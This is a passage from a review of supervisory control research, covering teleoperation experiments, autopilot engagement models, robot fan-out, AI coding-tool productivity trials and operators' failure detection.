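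A complete set of combinations would have required 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan reduced this to 680, partly by calculating some of the supervisory times instead of measuring them. For the nut and the valve, they used

supervisory time = time to reach the task by hand + running time of the program.

They calculated the supervisory time by adding the program's constant running time to the time a subject took to bring the hand to the nut in the manual runs. If a subject took 20 seconds to reach the nut with the joystick and the program ran for 40 seconds, the supervisory time would be 60 seconds, although nobody had done the job that way. The calculation assumes that people approach a nut the same way whether they or the computer will unscrew it. It also leaves out any hesitation before the operator presses the button.

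The subjects used stored programs, so none of the supervisory times included writing them. The experiment therefore compared hand control with a machine that was already programmed for the job. That comparison suits a test of premise 2, which is about how well the machine does the work, but it does not measure the effort of instructing the machine.

### Times and errors

The tasks were short. Brooks and Sheridan's plots of average times go up to 100 seconds for fetching the tool and 30 seconds for putting one block in a bucket. The table gives the outcome for each task.

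| Task | Manual modes that supervisory control did not beat on time | Errors under supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a tool | Master-slave with force feedback | Slightly fewer than with force feedback |
| Returning a tool | Master-slave with force feedback | Fewer than in the other three manual modes |
| Removing a nut | Master-slave with force feedback | Fewer than in every manual mode |
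| Sorting blocks | Both master-slave modes | Fewer than in manual control |
| Turning a valve | None with one camera view; the simpler modes with two | Far fewer than in manual control |
| Digging | Both master-slave modes | None, but no improvement on master-slave control |

In their paper on the same experiments, Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control improved on every manual mode except master-slave control with force feedback, which was slightly faster but more prone to error. In the table, however, an arm without force feedback also beat the computer at sorting blocks and digging, and the computer beat every manual mode at turning the valve when there was only one camera view.

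The finding that the force-feedback arm was more prone to error is also less certain than the finding about its speed. Brooks and Sheridan thought the difference in errors in the tool-fetching task was probably too small to be statistically supportable, and they did no significance tests. Most of their averages for the tool and nut tasks come from two trained people with five trials each. With so few people, a slight difference in speed might also have been reversed if others had been tested.

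The evidence that rate control was slower is much stronger, because both forms of it took longer than supervisory control on nearly every task. The ratios of completion time between the manual modes were roughly the same for trained and untrained people doing the same task, and other investigators had found similar trends. But untrained subjects gained considerably more from the computer than trained ones did, so the choice between hand control and supervision depends partly on how well trained the available operators are.

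Brooks and Sheridan related a task's difficulty to the number of directions the operator had to control. Once the arm's hand is on a valve, the operator only has to turn it. A nut also needs a pull to test whether it is free, sorting blocks requires movement in three directions, and fitting a tool onto the rack takes all six degrees of freedom. The disadvantage of rate control compared with a force-feedback arm generally grew in that order. An operator can move the hand in six directions at once naturally with a master-slave arm, but has to work out each movement with a panel of switches.

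This order has an exception. Under rate control, sorting blocks was harder than removing a nut, as expected from the count of directions. With a master-slave arm that had no force feedback, removing the nut was harder. Brooks and Sheridan's explanation is that an operator can pick up a block without feeling anything, so the lack of force feedback makes little difference. Unscrewing a nut involves continuous contact, and without force feedback the operator has to judge from a television picture whether the hand is pulling crookedly.

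A simpler control could also prevent errors. With switches, the operator could turn the wrist without changing the hand's position, as the valve required. Subjects using switches therefore had fewer collisions on that task than subjects using the master-slave arm without force feedback, whose hands could drift in any direction.

Supervisory control introduced a new kind of error. While sorting thirteen blocks in quick succession, subjects sometimes pressed the wrong button, and the computer carried the block to the wrong bucket. Under manual control, the typical errors were errors of movement, such as collisions, dropped blocks or missed buckets. When someone presses the wrong button, the movement is still smooth and accurate, so nothing in the movement itself reveals the mistake.

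The laboratory conditions favoured manual control. Brooks and Sheridan had planned to include transmission delays and slow camera pictures, but the equipment was not ready in time. They called the experiment a "best case" for manual control because either condition could only have made manual performance worse. Fatigue probably had little effect too, because the subjects rested between manual runs after complaining that they were tired and bored. They did the supervisory runs without rests, and nobody noted the same complaints. Brooks and Sheridan made this observation afterwards and did not measure fatigue.

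They had also hoped to find a level of complexity above which supervisory control is faster than hand control, but the results neither confirmed nor refuted that such a level exists.

### Why the force-feedback arm was faster

Brooks and Sheridan thought that a computer could in theory copy the best movement of an operator using the force-feedback arm, and so be at least as fast. They gave two practical reasons why it was slower. The computer spent time converting coordinates, calculating paths and checking its sensors. The subjects also made what Brooks and Sheridan called "adaptive, orchestrated motions", combining several movements into one and adjusting it on the way, while the computer followed a more rigid sequence.

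The long computing times were due to 1970s equipment. *Performance evaluation of a six-axis generalized force-reflecting teleoperator* describes a system that linked a hand controller to an industrial robot with a quite different shape. Although this link required a lot of calculation, the system ran its control loop a thousand times a second. Its computing delay was 5 milliseconds, a fortieth of the 0.2 seconds a person typically needs to react.

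The rigid sequences are harder to dismiss. In the sorting task, for example, the computer carried each block to its bucket and then returned the arm to where the operator had picked the block up. The operator had to start toward the next block from there, while a person working by hand could go directly from the bucket. This detour probably explains part of the advantage of both master-slave modes, and a better program could have eliminated the detour.

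The argument that a computer could copy the best human movement is convincing for the tool rack, which stays in the same place, but weaker for digging. The best path for a shovel depends on how the soil gives way, which differs with each scoop, so a recording of one excellent scoop might be a poor guide to the next. To match a skilled person at digging, the machine has to copy how the person responds to what they feel, and the programs of 1979 had only a few force thresholds for this.

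Brooks and Sheridan's argument therefore shows that the machine's disadvantage was not permanent, but not how much work it would take to remove. A machine that could match a person in principle is no help to someone choosing equipment until it is built.

### McCandlish's simulation

An earlier MIT experiment was less favourable to supervisory control. McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, simulated a pair of fingers that could move up, down and sideways on a computer screen. The operator set the fingers' speed with two knobs and had to pick up a block, carry it across and lower it into a hole with about 2 millimetres to spare. The block was heavy, so it responded sluggishly and tended to drift.

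The operator could use three automatic programs for the parts of the task that required precision. One closed the fingers on the block and lifted it, one felt for the hole by repeatedly lowering the block and moving it along, and one set the block down and let go. The operator started each with a switch and did everything else by hand.

Two students did the task with and without the programs. The table shows their average times and the number of commands they gave, with no delay and with a 12.8-second delay.

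| Delay | Automatic programs | Subject D.B. | Subject K.C. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90 s, 20.0 commands | 91 s, 22.0 commands |
| None | All three | 140 s, 18.7 commands | 129 s, 17.1 commands |
| 12.8 s | None | 260 s, 32.2 commands; in a later set, 210 s, 30.3 commands | 230 s, 24.2 commands |
| 12.8 s | All three | 207 s, 20.5 commands | 286 s, 16.4 commands |

Without a delay, the programs made the task about 50 per cent slower, which irritated both subjects. The difference is three to five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Premise 2 was false for these programs, at least for speed. The programs stopped the block before each new step, whereas a person could start the next movement while the block was still settling.

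With the long delay, the programs reduced the number of commands by about a third, and both subjects found the task much easier. But the programs did not clearly save time. K.C. took almost a minute longer with them. D.B. was much faster with them than in his first manual runs, but he was practically as fast when he later did the task by hand again, so practice could explain his improvement just as well as the programs could.

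McCandlish had expected the programs to save time by cutting out many of the waits between moves. K.C. gave about eight fewer commands with them, which would have saved him about 100 seconds if each had involved a full wait of 12.8 seconds. But McCandlish found that the operators still waited to see what had happened, though with less strain. They wanted an occasional picture while a program ran, to be sure it was doing what they intended.

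The programs did not make the task more reliable either. With the delay, K.C. failed six times while completing eleven successful runs with the programs, and six times while completing ten without them. In early trials, the subjects treated the task as fully automatic and merely pressed the switches, although they still had to judge distances and speeds before starting each program.

McCandlish had told the subjects to use as few commands as possible and not to hurry, so the times are a less reliable measure than the number of commands. Even so, the result is surprising, because his manual mode was rate control, which the computer beat easily in 1979. The difference between the tasks could explain this. The fingers moved in only two directions, and people learned to control them well with two knobs. An arm with six degrees of freedom is far harder to steer by rate control, so a computer that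 takes over the movement relieves the operator of much more work.

Other work from the period supported the more favourable result. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* described preliminary tests of a system in which operator and computer took turns. The tests showed shorter completion times than manual control and a preference for supervisory control. Whether a machine did the well-defined parts of a job faster therefore depended on the program and on the manual control it was compared with.

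### What force feedback is worth

In 1979, force feedback separated the exception from the other cases, but it does not always make people faster. Draper's *Human factors in telemanipulation* reviewed experiments on force feedback from the point of view of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which built and operated remote arms for nuclear and other hazardous work.

Several of the experiments found shorter average times with force feedback, but most had weaknesses. One used different arms for the tests with and without feedback, so the arms themselves could have caused the difference. Another found an advantage that disappeared as the subjects practised. In a third, the subjects' performance varied too much for a clear result.

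The evidence about quality is better. In one experiment that Draper describes, force feedback did not significantly shorten the task, but people made significantly fewer errors and pressed less hard on the parts. In another study, people moved continuously with force feedback, but when the experimenters removed it, they moved a little, checked the arm's position and moved again. This resembles the move-and-wait strategy that operators use when there is a delay. In both cases the operator lacks immediate information about what the arm is doing and pauses to get it from the picture.

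Draper expects force feedback to help most when the amount of force matters, when the operator has to fit parts together out of the camera's view, or when dust or damaged lenses spoil the picture. If the operator can see the same information clearly, force feedback adds little, because people tend to rely on vision. This agrees with the MIT results, in which subjects without force feedback sorted blocks faster than the computer but lost that advantage when removing a nut.

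Force feedback also makes the arm slower to respond, because the motors and linkages that press back on the operator's hand add friction and weight. According to Draper, force feedback shortens a task only if it does not make the arm less responsive.

Poor responsiveness seriously limits remote arms. When people make the small corrective movements at the end of a reach, their bare hands produce accelerations with frequencies of up to about 9 cycles per second, compared with only about 3 when they used one of the best remote arms of the time. Draper attributes the difference mainly to the friction and inertia of the hand control, and partly to the difficulty of judging distances on television.

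The arm's maximum speed matters too. Draper mentions that operators had trouble with an early remote arm limited to 0.61 metres a second, and that the trouble disappeared when engineers changed the gears to allow 0.91 metres a second.

One experiment in Draper's review separated the effects of using a remote arm and watching on television. People did a task with their own hands while looking directly at it, then with their own hands while watching it on television, and then with a remote arm and television. The arm slowed them down far more than the television did. Brooks and Sheridan had also cited a finding that divers worked about four times as fast as remote or crewed vehicles with mechanical arms.

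Even the best manual control in the MIT experiments was therefore much worse than a person's own hands. A computer that roughly matches an operator using a force-feedback arm may still be much slower than a diver or surgeon who can touch the work. In practice, computer control should be compared with the best manual method available, which is a remote arm in a radioactive cell or on a deep seabed, but may be a surgeon's own hand at an operating table.

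Controlling a remote arm by hand is also tiring. Draper reports that one person can do it for four hours but recommends changing operators after two. On long jobs, a computer slightly slower than a fresh operator could therefore finish sooner.

### Autonomous surgery and learned movement

Surgery has since provided a more demanding test of premise 2, because soft tissue moves and stretches when touched. In *Supervised Autonomous Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (2016), Shademan, Decker and colleagues had a robot sew together the cut ends of pigs' intestines under a surgeon's supervision. They compared it with expert surgeons using keyhole instruments, a remotely controlled robot, or their hands in open surgery. The autonomous robot spaced its stitches more evenly, and its joins withstood more pressure before leaking. But in living pigs, a surgeon sewing by hand in open surgery was much faster.

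The robot followed a plan that engineers had programmed, as SUPERMAN did. Newer robots learn from recordings of people at work, which is close to Brooks and Sheridan's idea that a computer could copy the operator's best movement. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a surgical robot in this way to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect to the gallbladder. It completed all 17 steps of the procedure without a person's help on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, none of which had been used in its training. It took longer than an expert surgeon.

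Training a robot only to imitate people does not push it to become faster than they are. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) let robots improve by trial and error while a person occasionally corrected them. On tasks such as assembling parts, the robots learned within a few hours to succeed almost every time. They succeeded about twice as often as robots trained only by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. This supports the view that the machine's slowness in 1979 was not inherent, at least for tasks that a robot can practise repeatedly. Such practice is much harder to arrange for surgery, where each failed attempt damages tissue.

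None of these studies repeats the MIT comparison with a force-feedback arm, and the remotely controlled robot in the intestine study did not return forces to the surgeon's hands. But the surgical results show a similar pattern, with the machine at least as accurate and a skilled person still faster. The 1979 exception therefore still holds for delicate contact work where speed matters and the person can feel what they are touching. It is now much weaker for work a robot can practise, and it was never a reason to prefer a joystick or a panel of switches.

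## The cost of delegating: when doing the task is quicker than handing it over

A machine that works as fast as a person can still be the slower choice, because somebody has to instruct it, start it and check the result. Premise 3 is that these steps take less time than doing the task by hand. The MIT experiments with the SUPERMAN arm could not test this premise because the programs were written before timing began. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, gives an everyday case in which it is false. A computer multiplies millions of times faster than a person, but someone who needs 28 × 34 once can work it out on paper faster than they could write a program to do it.

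### Where the curves cross

Sheridan and Verplank hypothesized that doing a simple task by hand is quicker than programming a computer to do it. They expected both methods to take longer as tasks became more complex, but the time for manual control to rise more steeply. Beyond some level of complexity, supervisory control would therefore be quicker, even counting the time to write the program.

The simplest version uses two straight lines and measures complexity crudely, as a number of steps c:

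hand time = h × c

supervisory time = s + r × c.

A task of c steps takes hc by hand and s + rc by computer, where h is the time per step by hand, s is the fixed time to set up the computer, and r is the time to program and run each step. The two times are equal when c = s ÷ (h − r), and tasks with fewer steps are quicker by hand. If setup takes two minutes, and each step takes 20 seconds by hand and 10 by computer, the times are equal at 12 steps. If each step takes as long by computer as by hand, doing the task by hand is always quicker.

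The same calculation applies when one job is repeated. Suppose an operator spends five minutes teaching an arm to remove a nut, and each nut then takes 60 seconds with the program and 80 with a joystick. After 15 nuts, the program has saved as much time as the teaching took. If the operator has a force-feedback arm and needs only 55 seconds per nut under manual control, the program is slower however many nuts there are.

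Brooks and Sheridan tried to draw the two curves from their own measurements. They had no independent measure of their six tasks' complexity, so they drew a straight line with an arbitrary slope for hand control and placed each task at the point on the line that matched its time by hand. Then they marked the same task's supervisory time directly above or below that point.

If complexity is a property of the task, the tasks should fall in the same order along the axis whichever hand control is used to draw the line. But the nut and the valve, for example, changed places between the joystick and the switches. Brooks and Sheridan concluded that either the relationship was not linear or the axis measured something other than complexity, so the experiment did not settle the hypothesis.

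The axis is more likely to be the problem, because how long a task takes by hand depends on the control as well as the task. Brooks and Sheridan similarly distinguish complexity from difficulty. A complicated movement through all six degrees of freedom is easy for the operator if turning a single joint happens to produce it.

Brooks and Sheridan suggested that supervisory control might be quicker than even manual control with a force-feedback arm when an operator strings several tasks together, because the arm then needs positioning by hand only once, at the start. They left this for others to test.

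### Five crews and an autopilot

Kirlik, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studied a much smaller act of delegation, switching on an autopilot. Participants flew a simulated scout helicopter over 100 square miles of partly forested country in 30-minute sessions. They scored points by finding cargo, bringing it home and engaging enemy craft. They also commanded four friendly helicopters by typing instructions, such as to load cargo or search a region. Most of these instructions could wait, but a few dealt with emergencies, in which any delay made the crew more likely to lose the use of a helicopter for the rest of the mission.

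The scout could fly by joystick or by autopilot. To engage the autopilot, the pilot moved a cursor to a destination on a map and pressed a button, and the autopilot found a way there around the trees. Under autopilot, the scout used more fuel and its top speed was only three quarters of its top speed under manual control, partly because of the computing the autopilot had to do. The scout was very stable. If the pilot looked away from the joystick to type, it coasted to a stop and hovered.

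In two-person crews, one person flew while the other typed. Kirlik analyzed the five people who had to do both jobs alone. The experimenters expected them to engage the autopilot before each typing session and take the joystick back afterwards, so that the scout would keep moving while they typed.

None of them did so. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one almost always flew by hand. The other two switched back and forth, but they were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times. They seemed, from informal observation, to prefer the joystick for precise flying. The map cursor was sometimes too coarse to put the scout close enough to a piece of cargo.

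Kirlik's main explanation is the engagement time, the time needed to instruct an automatic system and switch it on. Engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds and a typing session lasted 5 to 15, so the preparation could take from a third as long as the typing to twice as long. In an emergency, it also used up time that the other helicopter needed. Kirlik cites an earlier flight simulation by Berg and Sheridan (1985), in which people were reluctant to use an autopilot because the benefit did not outweigh the time and effort of engaging it.

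### A model of the pilot's choice

To find out what an ideal pilot would have done, Kirlik described the job as a Markov decision process. In this kind of model, someone chooses an action in each state of a system. How much they earn and which state comes next depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the system got there.

Kirlik's model has four states, defined by whether the scout is under manual control or on autopilot and whether there is something to type. In every state, the pilot can choose either mode of control. One unit of earnings is the value of one second of flight on autopilot.

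| State | If the pilot chooses manual control | If the pilot chooses the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, nothing to type | Earns M per second until an interruption comes | Earns nothing while engaging it |
| Manual, something to type | Types at once and earns nothing, because the scout has stopped | Loses P per second while engaging it, then types |
| Autopilot, nothing to type | Earns nothing while disengaging it | Earns 1 per second |
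| Autopilot, something to type | Earns nothing while disengaging it | Types at once and earns 1 per second |

The model has six parameters. Three describe the job: the average time between interruptions, their average length, and the penalty P for each second that an interruption has to wait. The other three describe the autopilot: the time to engage it, the time to disengage it, and M, the value of a second of manual flying compared with a second on autopilot. Kirlik fixed the average time between interruptions at 40 seconds, their average length at 10 seconds and the time to disengage at 1 second, and varied the rest. The best possible pilot would have had an M of about 2, by flying at full speed on half the fuel.

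A policy is a choice of action for each state, so two actions in four states give 2⁴ = 16 policies. Kirlik found the best one for each set of parameters with a standard algorithm. It starts with any policy, calculates the long-run earnings, replaces any action that another would improve on, and repeats this until no replacement helps. Only four policies ever came out best:

- *Always use the autopilot.* This is best whenever manual flying is worth no more than the autopilot.
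- *Always fly by hand.* This is best when the pilot is much better than the autopilot, and engaging it is slow or delays are costly.
- *Fly by hand and engage the autopilot for each interruption.* The designers had expected this policy. It is best when the pilot is better than the autopilot and engaging it is quick.
- *Fly by hand until the first interruption, then stay on autopilot.* This is best in some cases where the pilot is only slightly better. In the long run it earns the same as using the autopilot all the time.

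### Working out one case

Take a pilot whose manual flying is worth 1.4 times the autopilot's, and suppose that typing can wait without a penalty. If this pilot always flies by hand, each cycle consists of 40 seconds of flying and 10 seconds of typing with the scout at a standstill:

earnings per second = 40 × 1.4 ÷ 50 = 1.12.

A pilot who engages the autopilot for each interruption also earns 10 units while typing, which makes 66 per cycle. But the cycle is longer, because it includes the engagement time T and the 1 second to disengage:

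earnings per second = 66 ÷ (51 + T).

Engaging the autopilot each time and letting the scout stop are equally good when T = 66 ÷ 1.12 − 51, or about 7.9 seconds. If the autopilot is quicker than that, it is better to engage it each time; otherwise it is better to let the scout stop. Staying on autopilot throughout earns 1 per second, which is less than always flying by hand.

These sums use only average durations, although durations in Kirlik's model vary at random. The variation does not affect the comparison, because long-run earnings per second equal the average earnings per cycle divided by the average length of a cycle. For the same reason, it does not matter here that the model's exponential distribution is a poor match for the real interruptions. With an average of 10 seconds, that distribution would make about 60 per cent of interruptions shorter than 5 seconds or longer than 15,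 whereas nearly all the real ones fell between those limits.

Kirlik's published figures agree with the calculations. He gives earnings of 1.3 per second for engaging the autopilot every time, when engagement takes 1 second, and 1.1 per second for always flying by hand. He writes that manual flying is best when engagement takes more than seven seconds, but in his grid of results, which uses half-second steps, the best strategy changes between 7.5 and 8 seconds. He also puts the loss caused by the slow autopilot at about 15 per cent, based on the rounded figures. The unrounded figures, 1.27 and 1.12, differ by 12 per cent.

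Rearranging the sums gives a rule that applies beyond helicopters. Let m be what the person earns per second, on average, by never delegating. If E is the length of the interruption and D the time to disengage, it pays to engage the autopilot when

**E > m × (T + D) + P × T.**

The left side is the value the autopilot produces while the person is busy elsewhere. The right side is the value of the time spent switching it on and off, plus the penalty for keeping the other job waiting. The real autopilot took about 8 seconds to engage, so without a penalty the left side is 10 and the right side is 1.12 × 9, or 10.1. Using it as the designers intended therefore made almost no difference to the pilot.

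With a penalty, there was a lot to lose. The table shows the same pilot at three levels of P.

| Penalty P per second of delay | Longest engagement time worth accepting | Where the best policy changes in Kirlik's grid | Earnings per second if engaging takes 8 s (always by hand: 1.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9 s | Between 7.5 and 8 s | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.8 s | Between 2.5 and 3 s | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.5 s | Between 1 and 1.5 s | 0.44 |

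At the highest penalty, the designers' policy was best only if the autopilot took about a second to engage, however good the pilot was. Otherwise it was best to fly by hand either all the time or hardly ever, depending on the pilot's skill. Always flying by hand earns 40 × M ÷ 50, which exceeds the autopilot's 1 only if M is above 1.25.

The two people who left the autopilot on and the one who hardly used it could all have been right, if the first two were mediocre pilots and the third a good one. Kirlik says only that they may have been acting appropriately. He did not measure each person's M, and he admits that P could not be measured precisely, so the study does not show that each person chose the right policy. Five people would hardly have been enough to show this anyway. The study does show that a pilot who leaves the autopilot unused is not necessarily foolish or distrustful.

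The model also shows which improvement to the autopilot would have helped most. With a penalty of 2, an autopilot that flew 10 per cent better but still took 8 seconds to engage would not have helped the pilot in the example, who would still do best to fly by hand. Cutting the engagement time to 1 second would have raised the pilot's earnings by 10 per cent. Kirlik thought that running the model before building the system would almost certainly have led to a better autopilot.

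The result depends on the scout helicopter staying stable when nobody was flying it. An unstable helicopter would not have hovered while its pilot typed, and a pilot who relied on manual control through every interruption would have crashed. With such a helicopter, even a slow autopilot would be worth engaging, as long as the pilot could do so without neglecting the controls.

### One person with several machines

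A person with other work to do may save time by delegating to a machine that is much slower than they are. Suppose an inspection takes ten minutes by hand, while a robot needs half an hour, plus two minutes of instruction beforehand and one minute of checking afterwards. Someone who wants only that one result should do it by hand, because the robot's result comes 23 minutes later. If they have a long list of inspections, delegating takes three minutes of their time for each one instead of ten, and they can start the next robot while the first is working.

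The number of robots that one person can keep going is the *fan-out*. It depends on two times. The neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use as a measure of its autonomy. The interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to get it going again. For identical robots that work independently,

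fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1.

If a robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5. While the person attends to one robot, the other four are working. If each robot does the job at a third of the person's speed, four of them do more than the person could. If robots of the same speed need 60 seconds of attention for every 60 seconds of work, the fan-out is 2 and only one robot is working at any moment, so the person would do better alone.

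A person controlling five such robots is busy all the time, which is too much to ask. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under that limit, the person in the example could control only three robots.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested a version of the formula on simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. They divided a robot's *activity time*, the average time it makes progress after a command, by the interaction time. This gives the same result as the formula above if the robot keeps working while it receives instructions. For example, a car moves the whole time the driver is steering but can do almost nothing without the driver, so its fan-out is 1.

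Eight people raced each other for prizes, each with 18 robots, far more than they could use. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. They tried three kinds of robot. The simple robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot slid past obstacles as long as it was getting closer to the goal. The planning robot could detect obstacles within a certain radius and find a path around them.

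| Robot | Obstacles in 35% of the maze | Obstacles in 22% of the maze | Obstacles in 35%, smaller screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Interaction time is hard to observe because much of it is spent thinking, so Olsen and Wood tested the formula indirectly. People commanded all three robots the same way, by dragging a marker to where the robot should go, so the interaction time should have been the same for each. In the first set of races, activity time divided by fan-out was 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference, although activity time itself more than tripled from the simple robot to the planning one. On the smaller screen, where people had to scroll, this ratio rose by 25 to 46 per cent. The awkward display therefore reduced the number of robots a person could use, even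 though the robots were the same.

The formula worked less well at the extremes. When Olsen and Wood made the simple robots faster, the robots ran into obstacles sooner and the fan-out fell to 0.89, meaning that people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. With the bouncing robots, each interaction seemed to take more effort when more robots were running. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the work of watching all the robots, choosing the next one and remembering what it was doing. The effort of instructing a machine is therefore not quite fixed, and a calculation based on one robot will overestimate how well a person can manage ten.

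An initial attempt to measure neglect time, the time a robot can be left unattended, produced estimates that were too long. In the test, robots ran towards random goals until they stopped. In real use, people stepped in much earlier and set a nearer goal, because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. A designer who tests a machine without operators will therefore overestimate how long they will leave it alone.

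There also has to be enough work for every robot. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, they got in each other's way and the fan-out was low. The formula does not apply to machines that must work closely together, such as two robots pushing the same heavy box, because neither can wait while the operator attends to the other.

### Machines that wait for attention

The basic formula assumes that the person turns to each machine as soon as it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting (WT):

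fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

If the robots in the earlier example wait 15 seconds each time for the person to get to them, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3 (60 ÷ 30 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell regard even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

A machine may wait because its operator is busy with another machine or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. To compare these two delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military aircraft on bombing missions. The aircraft followed planned routes automatically. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. Each person completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

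Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed attention averaged 264 seconds. In some of these longer waits, for example, someone forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target. In the busier session, including the waits in the formula cut the predicted number of aircraft by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how the computer helped the operator.

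The smallest reduction, 36 per cent, came with the most automatic version, in which the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. A less successful version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule, and the operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the operators' trouble with the scheduling aid suggests that help with supervision can take more attention than it saves.

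### Programmers and AI agents

Programmers who delegate to AI agents also have to write instructions, wait and check the result. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced developers carried out 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have since improved so much that this result is mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less, though neither result ruled out there being no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks from the study that they did not want to do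 without AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to time individual tasks. For them, as for a person supervising five robots, the time spent instructing and checking matters more than how long each agent takes. Better agents can work for longer between instructions, but a programmer who spots a misspelt word will still correct it faster than they could describe it to an agent.

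## What supervising does to the operator: noticing faults and keeping skill

An operator who hands a job to an automatic controller may have to take it back. Premise 4 is that a supervisor can still notice a failure and take over. A person can lose either ability and keep the other. A pilot may spot a fault at once but be too out of practice to fly the aircraft, or may still fly well but fail to notice the fault.

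*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes normal supervision as a search task. The supervisor scans many readings to check that each is within its limits, and otherwise has little to do. When something goes wrong, they have to take active control again, using whatever they learned while only watching.

### Steering or watching: the tracking experiments

A person who is steering a machine may notice faults sooner than someone who only watches it, even though the watcher has nothing else to do. The person steering knows what they have just told the machine to do, and can compare its response with the one they expected.

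Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, compared the two. Five students from a flight training course used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while random disturbances pushed the cursor about. About every half minute, the computer switched the stick from mainly setting the cursor's speed to mainly setting its acceleration, which is harder to control. The students squeezed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they had not responded after six seconds, the cursor went back to normal.

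In half of the trials, an autopilot steered and the student only watched. Wickens and Kessel gave the autopilot a delay, adjusted for each student so that the autopilot tracked about as accurately as the student did by hand. In some trials the students also did a side task with the other hand, controlling the unstable line that Allen and Jex used to test their crewmen. The line's error grew at a fixed rate of 0.5 or 1 per second, well within what a person can control.

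All five students noticed the changes faster when they were steering, but on average they also missed more of them. A response in a six-second interval without a change counted as a false alarm.

| Side task | Steering: changes noticed | Steering: false alarms | Watching: changes noticed | Watching: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 12% | 69% | 14% |
| Easy | 40% | 12% | 64% | 13% |
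| Harder | 35% | 11% | 52% | 18% |

Wickens and Kessel used a measure of accuracy that combines hits and false alarms, and concluded that the students were only slightly less accurate when steering. I find the raw figures less reassuring, because a student steering with no other task still missed half of the changes. Whether speed or accuracy matters more depends on the machine. If a fault makes an aircraft uncontrollable within two seconds, a fast response is worth some misses. In a chemical process that takes an hour to overheat, it is better to be slow and miss fewer faults.

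The recordings suggest why steering had both effects. When the cursor began to respond differently, the students who were steering moved the stick faster to compensate, and Wickens and Kessel think the students felt themselves doing this. Their detections accumulated quickly for the first second or so after a change, then much more slowly. By then the students had adapted, which brought the cursor back towards the target and left less visible error on the screen. The autopilot did not adapt, so the error remained visible to a student who was watching.

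The part of this explanation about feeling is uncertain. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes a later experiment in which the same researchers compared a stick that resisted the hand with one that did not. They expected people to notice fewer faults without the resistance, but detection did not get worse. This does not rule out the explanation, because people can sense their own arm moving even without resistance.

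The same five students both steered and watched, so they could use what they had learned from steering when they watched. Wickens and Kessel therefore expected a larger difference if separate groups did the steering and the watching. In Kessel and Wickens (1982), *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, eighteen people either steered or watched, and those who steered noticed faults faster and more accurately. People who had steered first were better at noticing faults when they later watched, but practice at watching did not help people who went on to steer. A supervisor who has never controlled the machine by hand may therefore be worse at supervising it.

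### Steering or watching: the cockpit experiments

Experiments in a flight simulator gave the opposite result. In Ephrath and Curry (1977), *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, professional pilots (fifteen, according to Gawron) flew landing approaches in simulated low visibility. An autopilot controlled the aircraft's alignment with the runway, its descent, both or neither. The pilots noticed faults significantly faster in tasks the autopilot was controlling than in those they were flying by hand. They missed some faults in the tasks they flew by hand, but none in the automated ones.

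*Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) considered these approaches together with simpler tracking experiments, in which the person steering did much better. *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (Van den Eijkel, 2023) summarises both sets of results. In the first tracking experiment, people who were steering noticed a change in about one second, and people who were watching took three to five times as long. A third group moved a stick that had no effect, while the screen replayed the errors of someone who had been steering. They took about 50 per cent longer than the real controllers, so even a false sense of control seemed to help. But in a second experiment, the computer disconnected the stick two seconds before the change, and the deceived people were as slow as those who only watched.

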